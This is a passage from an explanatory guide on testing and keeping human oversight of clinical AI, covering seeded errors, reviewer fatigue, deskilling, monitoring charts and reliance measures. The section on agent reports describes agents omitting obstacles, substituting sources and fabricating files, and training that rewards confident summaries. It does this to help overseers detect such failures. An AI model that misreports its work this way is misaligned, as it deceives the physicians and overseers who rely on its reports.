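- Use an old recording with a known result and a fictional patient record. Never change the label of a real patient.
- Reveal the error after the physician has decided but before the decision takes effect. If the reveal came first, physicians could learn to wait for it.
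- Block every order, letter and export from the fictional record, in case the reveal fails.
- Leave seeded errors out of the clinic's error counts and out of any data that the developer uses to retrain the software.
- Let staff pause the seeding during an emergency.

The clinic should tell staff that it plants errors, but not when. If it plants 50 errors a week and the team catches 60% of them, the team's weekly catch rate would be accurate to within about 14 percentage points. Measuring one physician's catch rate that precisely would take almost a year. A physician who normally catches 60% of planted errors will miss both of two planted errors 16% of the time, so two misses don't justify a reprimand.

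### Limiting how much one person reviews

No experiment described here establishes how many outputs one person can safely review. The number must depend on how long each check takes, how hard the errors are to see and what else the person has to do. A clinic can estimate it by plotting the share of seeded errors that each physician catches against the number of recordings the physician has already reviewed that day. If that share drops after 30 recordings, the limit should be below 30.

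Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the work is more complex. Either pattern could mean that the reviewer has stopped paying attention or has become more skilled, so the clinic needs seeded errors as well as timings. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve the measure instead of the oversight.

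They also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes work among several people. These measures don't depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue. The clinic should also remove targets that reward speed, because a physician who has to finish 40 recordings by noon will probably not use a break to recover.

When the clinic has too many labels to review, it can choose which ones to check based on risk. Suppose its staff have time to recheck 200 of 1,000 labels a week, which takes just under seven hours.

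| Labels | Number | Second looks | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as doubtful | 114 | 114 | Most of the errors are here |
| Unflagged "normal" labels for babies | 60 | 60 | A missed murmur could do most harm |
| All the rest | 826 | 26, chosen at random | Shows whether the other two groups are still the right ones |

The random checks are the clinic's only way to learn about errors that the flag does not detect. They will seem a waste of time, because most weeks they will find nothing. But after 12 weeks, the clinic would have checked 312 labels in this group. If all were right, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the group's labels were wrong.

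### Keeping the skill to check

A rested physician with enough time can still miss a murmur after years of relying on the label. Bainbridge predicted this loss of skill in 1983, and there is now some direct evidence of it in medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published an observational study of colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

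The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 10.5 points. Because the researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, different patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. It is still worrying because the doctors were experienced and only a few months had passed.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show weaker connectivity between brain regions. This evidence is much less informative for a clinic, because brain connectivity does not measure how well someone detects errors. They share Bainbridge's more relevant concern that beginners may never develop the skill at all.

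Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. In the clinic, physicians could spend one session a week judging recordings with the label hidden, then see the label before they make a final decision. The patient still benefits from the software, and the clinic gets a record of the physicians' unaided judgements. The clinic should compare those judgements with later echocardiograms to check that physicians have kept their skill, since practice doesn't guarantee it. Trainees probably need more of these sessions than experienced physicians.

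### Charts that show what no operator can see

Even skilled and attentive physicians cannot see a change that is spread across the whole hospital. People in the systemic layer described by Gaube and colleagues can see it because they work with data collected over days or weeks and compare groups of people. For the heart-sound software, a quality team could chart the mix of labels, how often physicians reject them, and the results for subgroups.

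A team can monitor the mix of labels without knowing which ones were right. Suppose the software normally labels 20% of recordings "abnormal". With 1,000 recordings a week, chance alone would rarely move that share outside 16% to 24% (three standard deviations either way). A week at 27% would stand out, whereas one physician with 20 recordings could see anywhere from none to nine "abnormal" labels by chance. Real weeks vary more than this calculation suggests because referrals come in waves, so the team should set its limits from past weeks. The mix alone also can't show whether a shift comes from a fault or a real change in patients.

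A rise in the rejection rate suggests that the software has become worse or that physicians have become more suspicious. A steady or falling rate is harder to interpret.

| What has changed | Wrong labels | Catch rate | Keep rate | Labels rejected | Errors missed per 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 60% | 90% | 12.5% | 20 |
| The software is worse | 10% | 60% | 90% | 15.0% | 40 |
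| Physicians check less | 5% | 40% | 94% | 7.7% | 30 |
| Both | 10% | 40% | 94% | 9.4% | 60 |

If the software gets worse while physicians check less, they reject fewer labels and miss three times as many errors. A manager who looked only at the rejection rate might conclude that the software had improved. Seeded errors help distinguish better software from less checking because they directly measure the share of errors physicians catch. A random audit measures the software's error rate.

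The overall error rate can hide a large rise in one subgroup. Suppose one branch clinic makes 50 of the 1,000 recordings and buys new stethoscopes, and its error rate rises from 5% to 25%. The hospital's overall error rate rises only from 5% to 6%, which could be normal weekly variation. If the team audited 25 of the branch's recordings each week, it would find five or more errors in about 79% of weeks after the change, compared with under 1% before. The team should choose a few subgroups in advance, such as age band, site and stethoscope model, because if it compares 50 groups every week, some will look alarming by chance.

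To make sure someone acts on the chart, the quality team should also decide in advance who checks for a software update, new equipment or a different group of patients, and at what point the named cardiologist suspends the software.

### Overseeing agents through long tasks

An agent creates more to review than software that returns a label. Suppose the clinic uses one to find children who are overdue for an echocardiogram. It opens files, writes small programs, compares dates and drafts letters, and it may ask permission at many of these steps. The person answering these requests has to supervise the agent while trying to finish their own work. Mitchell and colleagues describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving requests without paying close attention.

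Mitchell and colleagues also describe shortcuts that experienced programmers take when supervising coding agents. Some treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code that passes its tests must be correct. The researchers conclude that current ways of building and using agents damage the abilities that oversight requires. They add that developers may make this worse if they use approvals to train the next model. A tired person is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim, so training could reward such summaries over ones that encourage careful checking. This feedback loop is plausible, but the researchers do not measure it, and they do not test most of the remedies they propose.

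Amazon responds to fatigue by relying less on repeated approvals. Brandwine calls its approach "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the log records that it acted on behalf of a named person, who remains responsible for what it does. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, and Amazon sets a maximum set of permissions for each agent and narrows it further for each task.

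Permissions matter because accountability alone does not prevent an agent's mistakes or restore a database it deleted. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that Amazon also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer human checks, because it sells services for running agents at scale. But Amazon still uses human review, and according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, it added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after a series of incidents. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent drew from an outdated internal page.

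The two positions are closer than they first appear, since Mitchell and colleagues also want to save people's attention for decisions that need judgement. Suppose an agent makes 120 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. If rules can safely handle 110 routine requests, such as reading a file in a protected copy of the data, a person needs to review only the other ten. Provided that all the harmful requests are among those ten, about one in 83 of the requests the person sees is harmful, 12 times the original rate.

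For the overdue echocardiograms, the agent could read files and draft letters without asking, but a physician would have to approve the complete batch before any letters were sent. A program could first check that every letter has a matching patient and a valid address. The physician would then spend the review deciding whether these children need an appointment.

#### Reports that leave out obstacles

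After an agent finishes a long task, most people read its report and not its log. If the agent could not open one ward's records, it might produce a list from the other wards without mentioning the gap. Every name on the list could be correct, so checking the names would not reveal the problem.

Research cited by Mitchell and colleagues describes more serious cases, in which some agents that ran into obstacles gave unsupported results, replaced unavailable sources with others, or fabricated files. A physician who reads only the agent's report could mistake any of these for finished work.

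An ordinary program can compare the log with the task and put the result above the agent's report: "Opened 11 of 12 ward files. Could not open: Ward 7." Mitchell and colleagues also describe planting impossible tasks, such as asking an agent to summarise a deleted file, to see whether it reports the failure. The clinic can run this test on a copy of its records before it relies on the agent's reports, and again after each update.

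#### What a scientist noticed that the agents did not

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-Ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) recorded who caught errors during long agent tasks. One scientist directed a team of Claude agents that ran X-ray measurements of tiny particles over three sessions totalling more than 50 active hours. A lead agent assigned work to specialist agents, which controlled the instrument, analysed the data and chose the next measurement. An AI audit of the transcripts then identified who had introduced, caught and fixed each corrected error, and the researchers compared samples of the audit with judgements by people and by OpenAI models.

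The lead agent introduced 45% to 61% of the errors and caught 41% to 48%, including many of its own. The table shows how often the scientist and the lead agent each caught errors introduced by others, as a share of all corrections.

| Session | Caught by the scientist | Caught by the lead agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 8% | 25% |
| 3 | 18% | 22% |

The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text in the transcripts, so these shares are substantial. The scientist and the agents also found different kinds of errors. Agents often found problems in code and logs, and corrected the scientist's slips, such as the wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten. The scientist often found problems by looking at plots. In the third session, the lead agent confirmed that the minimum distance between measurements was 0.01 mm, but the scientist saw in a plot that the points still lay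 on a 0.05 mm grid. An agent then found that the program was not applying the setting.

The audit counts only errors that somebody corrected, so nobody can calculate a catch rate from it. It also covers only one scientist at one instrument, who had scarce equipment time and a strong interest in the result. Someone approving routine letters every afternoon may be much less attentive.

Even so, the plot suggests what to show the person overseeing the clinic's agent. A physician who knows the hospital would see at once from a chart of overdue children by ward that Ward 7 has none, but would probably miss this in a log of several thousand lines.

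## Testing whether operators catch errors and misuse

Before launch, a clinic can test whether its flags, screens, checks and training work together, and it can repeat the test after each change to the software or the screen. The test may show that physicians ignore a good flag when the waiting room is full, or that they catch every wrong label but misuse correct ones by sending them to an insurer.

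### Setting up the test

The plan below would suit a hospital group with several clinics. Each physician needs about two hours, at two minutes per recording, plus the time for the requests.

| Part | What the clinic does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Picks 30 physicians at random from the rota, including new staff and night shifts | Volunteers may be keener than their colleagues |
| Working conditions | Uses the real screen, the usual time limit and messages that need answers | Spare time makes checking look easier than it is |
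| Wrong outputs | Includes 8 among 40 labelled recordings, two for each of four hazards | An overall figure could hide a hazard that nobody catches |
| Correct outputs | Makes the other 32 labels correct, including some that look wrong | Measures the keep rate |
| Unaided work | Adds 20 recordings without labels | Shows what physicians can do without the software |
| Requests | Sends each physician six requests for labels, three of them misuse | Shows whether physicians stop misuse without blocking proper use |

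Physicians can't score well just by being suspicious, because some of the correct labels look wrong. Peh and colleagues recommend including true but surprising statements alongside the errors for the same reason. They also record how long people take but don't score it, because someone who passes on the AI's output without reading it will always be fastest.

For the heart-sound software, the clinic can replay labels the software got wrong. For a chatbot, it may need to plant errors. When Peh and colleagues instructed a model to state a falsehood about a candidate's documents, the model refused and sometimes revealed the plan in its reply. They now have a program insert the error after the model replies. They also found that a current model, given a faulty draft and its source, corrected every planted error in all 15 runs. If software can find an error that easily, the clinic should have software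 look for it and test physicians on the errors that remain.

Seeded misuse takes more staging than seeded errors. Someone posing as an insurer might email for a list of labels, a colleague might ask about a neighbour's child, or a clerk might attach an expired label to a referral. Each case should be paired with a similar legitimate one, such as a cardiologist's request for the labels of a shared patient, because a physician who refuses both has not recognised the misuse. Peh and colleagues count a refusal as a false alarm if no written rule forbids the action, and say the person should instead raise the matter with whoever has the right to decide. The clinic should also send test requests to clerks and managers, since misuse often happens after the output has left the physician. These requests need the same safeguards as seeded errors in live work.

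One label in five is wrong in this test, as in the practice session. Errors are rarer at work, so operators will probably catch a smaller share of them there. You can later measure the drop by seeding errors in live work.

### The person alone, the AI alone, and both together

The catch rate should be compared with how often physicians judge the same recordings correctly without the label. If physicians catch 60% of wrong labels but would have judged 75% of those recordings correctly unaided, the labels made them less accurate on those recordings. The clinic therefore needs to measure the accuracy of physicians alone, the software alone, and physicians using the software. Each recording should appear with a label for some physicians and without one for others. The clinic can then split the unaided answers by whether the software was right, as Shi and colleagues did.

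The clinic has to measure the software's accuracy on a random sample of ordinary recordings, because the seeded errors fix its accuracy in the test at 80%. The clinic then applies the catch and keep rates from the test to the error rate it sees in practice.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) made these comparisons across ten datasets, with over 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. People with AI advice did about 5.5 percentage points better than people working alone when the AI was right, and 5.3 points worse when it was wrong. The harm didn't show in the average because the AI was right 77% of the time.

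Unaided answers also let a clinic estimate how other arrangements would perform. Berger and colleagues used recorded answers to simulate one in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person decides if they disagree. This arrangement was 4.45 points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in between a fifth and a half of cases. When the AI was wrong, the arrangement did about 12 points worse than showing the advice. People often make mistakes on the same cases as an AI, and when the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person agreed with the first only 47% of the time. A clinic that is mainly worried about missed murmurs could choose the wrong arrangement if it looked only at overall accuracy.

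Combined scores can mislead in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, so the explanations did not help them catch errors.

The clinic should also decide beforehand what counts as success. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding standards. The first is handover, in which people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The second is error detection, in which they recognise bad outputs and decide whether to override them. The third is synergy, in which people and AI together outperform either alone. A test with seeded errors measures error detection directly, and the three comparisons measure synergy. To test handover, the clinic could switch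 the software off halfway through a session and see whether physicians can carry on.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Suppose the clinic tests two screen designs. With design A, physicians catch 70% of wrong labels and reject 10% of correct ones. With design B, they catch 85% and reject 30%. Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for the difference. One is *sensitivity* (*d′*), the ability to tell wrong labels from correct ones, which the clinic calculates as before from the catch and keep rates. The other is the *response criterion*, *c*, which measures how much evidence physicians need before they reject a label:

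*c* = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(share of correct outputs rejected)]

Here *z* is a position on the standard bell curve. A positive *c* means physicians are reluctant to reject labels, and a negative *c* means they reject them readily. For design A, *d′* is *z*(70%) − *z*(10%), which is 0.524 − (−1.282), or 1.81. For design B, *d′* is 1.036 − (−0.524), or 1.56.

| Design | Catch rate | Correct labels rejected | *d′* | *c* |
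|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| B | 85% | 30% | 1.56 | −0.26 |
| A, if physicians rejected labels more readily | 85% | 22% | 1.81 | −0.13 |

Design B made physicians more suspicious but no better at telling correct labels from wrong ones. The last row shows the theory's prediction if physicians kept design A but lowered their criterion until they caught as many errors as with B. They would reject 22% of correct labels, compared with 30% with B.

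Design B could still be the better choice if those were the only two options. The table below shows the harm per 1,000 labels when 50 are wrong, where one needless rejection counts as one unit of harm.

| Harm of a missed error | Accept every label | Design A | Design B | Design A, readier to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 250 | 170 | 323 | 247 |
| 20 units | 1,000 | 395 | 435 | 360 |
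| 50 units | 2,500 | 845 | 660 | 585 |

B does less harm than A when a missed error is more than about 25 times as harmful as a needless rejection. If a missed error is only five times as harmful, B does more harm than having no human check.

The clinic can calculate the best criterion from the harm that each kind of mistake does there. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) derives it from how common errors are, how well the person or sensor detects them, and the ratio of harms to benefits. With the same bell curves as above, the best criterion is *c* = ln(*β*)/*d′*, where *β*, the evidence threshold given earlier, is the odds that a label is correct, multiplied by the harm of a needless rejection and divided by the harm of a missed error. For design A, with the harm of a missed error set at 50 units, *β* is 0.38 and the best *c* is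 about −0.54. Physicians would then catch 92% of errors and reject 36% of correct labels. Many would find that rejection rate excessive until someone explained the harms used to calculate it.

Telling physicians the costs may not move their criterion by the intended amount, and real judgements may not follow bell curves. The clinic should therefore explain the costs and test again rather than rely on the predicted figures.

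Small tests also produce perfect scores, for which *z* is infinite. Peh and colleagues suggest adding 0.5 to the number of successes and 1 to the number of cases when calculating each rate. A physician who catches all 8 errors then has a catch rate of 8.5/9, or 94%.

### How many errors the test needs

If physicians catch 28 of 40 seeded errors with one design, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 82%. If they catch 34 of 40 with another design, the rate is 85%, with an interval from about 71% to 93%. The intervals overlap, so 40 errors per design is too few to tell the designs apart reliably.

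The next table shows how many judgements each design needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between A and B, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Difference | Wrong labels judged | Correct labels judged |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rates of 70% and 85% | 121 | none |
| Rejection of 10% and 30% of correct labels | none | 62 |
| *d′* of 1.81 and 1.56 | about 690 | about 2,740 |

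A test of ordinary size can therefore show that physicians using B catch more errors and reject more correct labels, but probably not that they are worse at telling wrong labels from correct ones. Few clinics could run a test large enough to show this, but they can put both rates into the harm calculation, then repeat it with the ends of each interval to see whether the preferred design changes.

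These numbers are correct only if every judgement is independent, but judgements by the same physician tend to resemble each other. If each physician judges *m* wrong labels and those judgements have a correlation of *ρ*, the clinic needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many judgements. With eight wrong labels per physician and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.7, so each design needs 206 judgements instead of 121, which takes 26 physicians.

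The choice of recordings matters too. Peh and colleagues cite evidence from educational testing that a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they get. If thirty physicians all judge the same eight wrong labels, the clinic will learn much less about how they handle the software's other errors than about how they handle those eight. The clinic should draw each physician's errors from a larger pool.

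For misuse, the clinic may hope to see no failures. A formula that Peh and colleagues use for repeated AI runs gives an upper limit on the failure rate after such a result. If staff correctly handle all 29 independent misuse requests in a test, the clinic can be 95% confident that they would fail on fewer than 10% of such requests. Showing a failure rate below 5% with the same confidence requires 59 requests with no failures.

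### Other measures of reliance

The catch rate does not show why a physician accepted a wrong label. The physician may have misheard the heart independently, or heard the murmur and then deferred to the software. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these cases by having people answer before and after they see the advice. They define two measures:

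- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which people switch to the right answer, out of those where they began wrong and the AI was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which people keep their right answer, out of those where they began right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose the software mislabels 40 recordings. A physician judges 30 of them correctly before seeing the label and sticks to 24 of those answers. Relative self-reliance is 24/30, or 80%, but the catch rate is only 24/40, or 60%. The physician abandoned six correct answers after seeing the label, which a better screen might prevent. The physician was already wrong about the other ten, and preventing those errors calls for practice in listening, or an echocardiogram. Relative self-reliance leaves out those ten errors, although they would harm patients just as much, so it can explain a catch rate but not replace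 it.

Measuring reliance this way also changes the task, because physicians have to commit to an answer before they see the label. If the clinic's real screen shows the label immediately, the main test should too, and a smaller session can collect answers from before and after physicians see the label.

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72%, meaning that people abandoned a right answer for wrong advice 28% of the time. Relative AI reliance was 30%, meaning that they abandoned a wrong answer for right advice 30% of the time. They switched about equally often whether or not the AI was right, so they showed almost no ability to tell the difference, although Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, people did a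 little better, switching to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time.

Researchers have not agreed on a standard set of measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found three main approaches:

| Approach | What it compares | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | The AI's advice and the final decision | 10 |
| Appropriateness | The first answer, the advice and the final decision, leaving out cases where the first answer matched the advice | 10 |
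| Dominance | All eight combinations of right and wrong, to show whether the AI's influence helped or harmed | 2 |

Some studies also reported how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, but neither figure measures whether the AI was right. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay participants or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI, so a clinic cannot use their catch rates as targets. Raees and Papangelis add that most of these measures treat an output as either right or wrong, which suits a heart-sound label better than a two-page summary. For a summary, the clinic can score each factual statement separately and count each important omission as an error.

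A trust questionnaire takes much less effort than these tests, but it measures attitude rather than behavior. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them, although explanations had changed how often people followed correct advice. Asking people how much they rely on the AI is not much better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's ratings of their own reliance explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice. Even if the ratings matched behavior perfectly, they would not show whether the advice people followed was right. Questionnaires are still useful for finding out why a design failed, for example because physicians did not understand the flag.

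### Labelling the test material

An experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers suggests that presenting seeded errors as a colleague's work, to avoid making physicians suspicious of the software, would change the result. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each teacher a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. A checklist stated which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark. Half the teachers saw work with four correct answers, so the mark was three points too low, and the rest saw work with only one, so it was three points too high. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to a human colleague or an AI grader.

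| Mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less fully when they thought it came from an AI, leaving an error about 22% larger after adjustment. The label made no clear difference to how fully teachers corrected the lenient mark. The interval for that estimate is wide, but in an analysis of both groups together, the label's effect did depend on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient.

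The reason for the effect is less clear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers saw a harsh AI as more competent, and in their analysis, they attribute much of the effect to this. But teachers gave their opinions of the grader after marking the work, and the paper reports that they rated human graders as more able in both situations. The experiment also used one exercise per teacher and a checklist that real marking rarely provides.

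The clinic can apply the finding without knowing what explains it. Seeded errors should carry the same label as real output. If physicians normally see "Software label: normal", the test should show those words. If a clerk normally receives the result in a letter that never mentions software, the test letter should not mention it either. The clinic also needs to seed both false "normal" and false "abnormal" labels and measure a separate catch rate for each, because a label's source may affect the two rates differently.

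Instructions can also distort the result. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of participants warned about AI errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who were not warned. A test that opens with "some of these labels are wrong" may therefore lead staff to notice more errors than they would in ordinary work. The clinic can tell staff months ahead that it runs such tests, then begin the session with only the instructions that physicians see every day.

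### Deciding whether to launch, redesign or remove the check

The clinic should write down its thresholds before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to accept whatever they show. Research does not supply universal thresholds, because the right ones depend on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose the cardiologists want physicians to catch at least 60% of false "normal" labels. If the test includes 60 judgements of such labels, physicians would have to catch at least 44 (73%) for the lower end of the 95% interval to reach 60%. They would have to catch slightly more after allowing for repeated judgements by the same people.

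| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Physicians with the software do less harm than either alone, and every hazard and the keep rate meet their minimums | Launch, and test again after each update |
| The combination does less harm than either alone, but misses a minimum | Redesign the part that failed, then retest |
| Physicians do less harm without the software | Do not launch, or keep the label hidden until physicians have decided |
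| The software does less harm alone, even after a redesign | Consider removing the human check on those outputs |

These measures help the clinic choose a redesign. If *d′* is low, physicians need better evidence, such as a quick replay or an echocardiogram. If *d′* is acceptable but physicians reject too few labels given the harm a wrong one could cause, the clinic can explain that harm or change the instruction beside the flag. If physicians let misuse through, the clinic needs clearer limits or a second person's approval, because better listening will not help.

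For the last row, a simple calculation shows when a check does more harm than good. If a share *e* of outputs is wrong, checking reduces harm only if a missed error is more than

(1 − *e*)/*e* × (share of correct outputs rejected ÷ catch rate)

times as harmful as a needless rejection. When 5% of labels are wrong, the figure is 2.7 for design A and 6.7 for design B. If the software improves until only 1% are wrong, the figures rise to 14 and 35. A check that was worthwhile at launch can therefore become harmful as the software gets better, even if the physicians perform exactly as before. The formula leaves out the physicians' time, which makes the case for checking weaker still.

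Some evidence suggests that dividing cases between people and AI can work better than having people use AI help. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. The researchers conclude that, unless people can correct those mistakes, most cases should go to either a person or the AI alone. The clinic could apply this by sending doubtful recordings to a physician who never sees the label.

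Physicians who check the software's labels also notice spoiled recordings, patients outside the tested range and improper requests, so any test of whether the software does better alone has to include those hazards. If the hospital stopped checking individual labels, it would still need random audits, a person with the authority to suspend the software, and legal advice on whether a physician must approve each result. It could first remove the check for one low-risk group of recordings, and restore it if audits find more errors than expected from the test.

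After an update, the test needs new errors, just as the practice session does. The clinic should also keep a few old recordings, which Peh and colleagues call anchor items, in every round so that it can tell whether the physicians have changed or the test has become harder. It must keep these recordings out of training sessions, because physicians who remember the answers can give them without listening for the errors.
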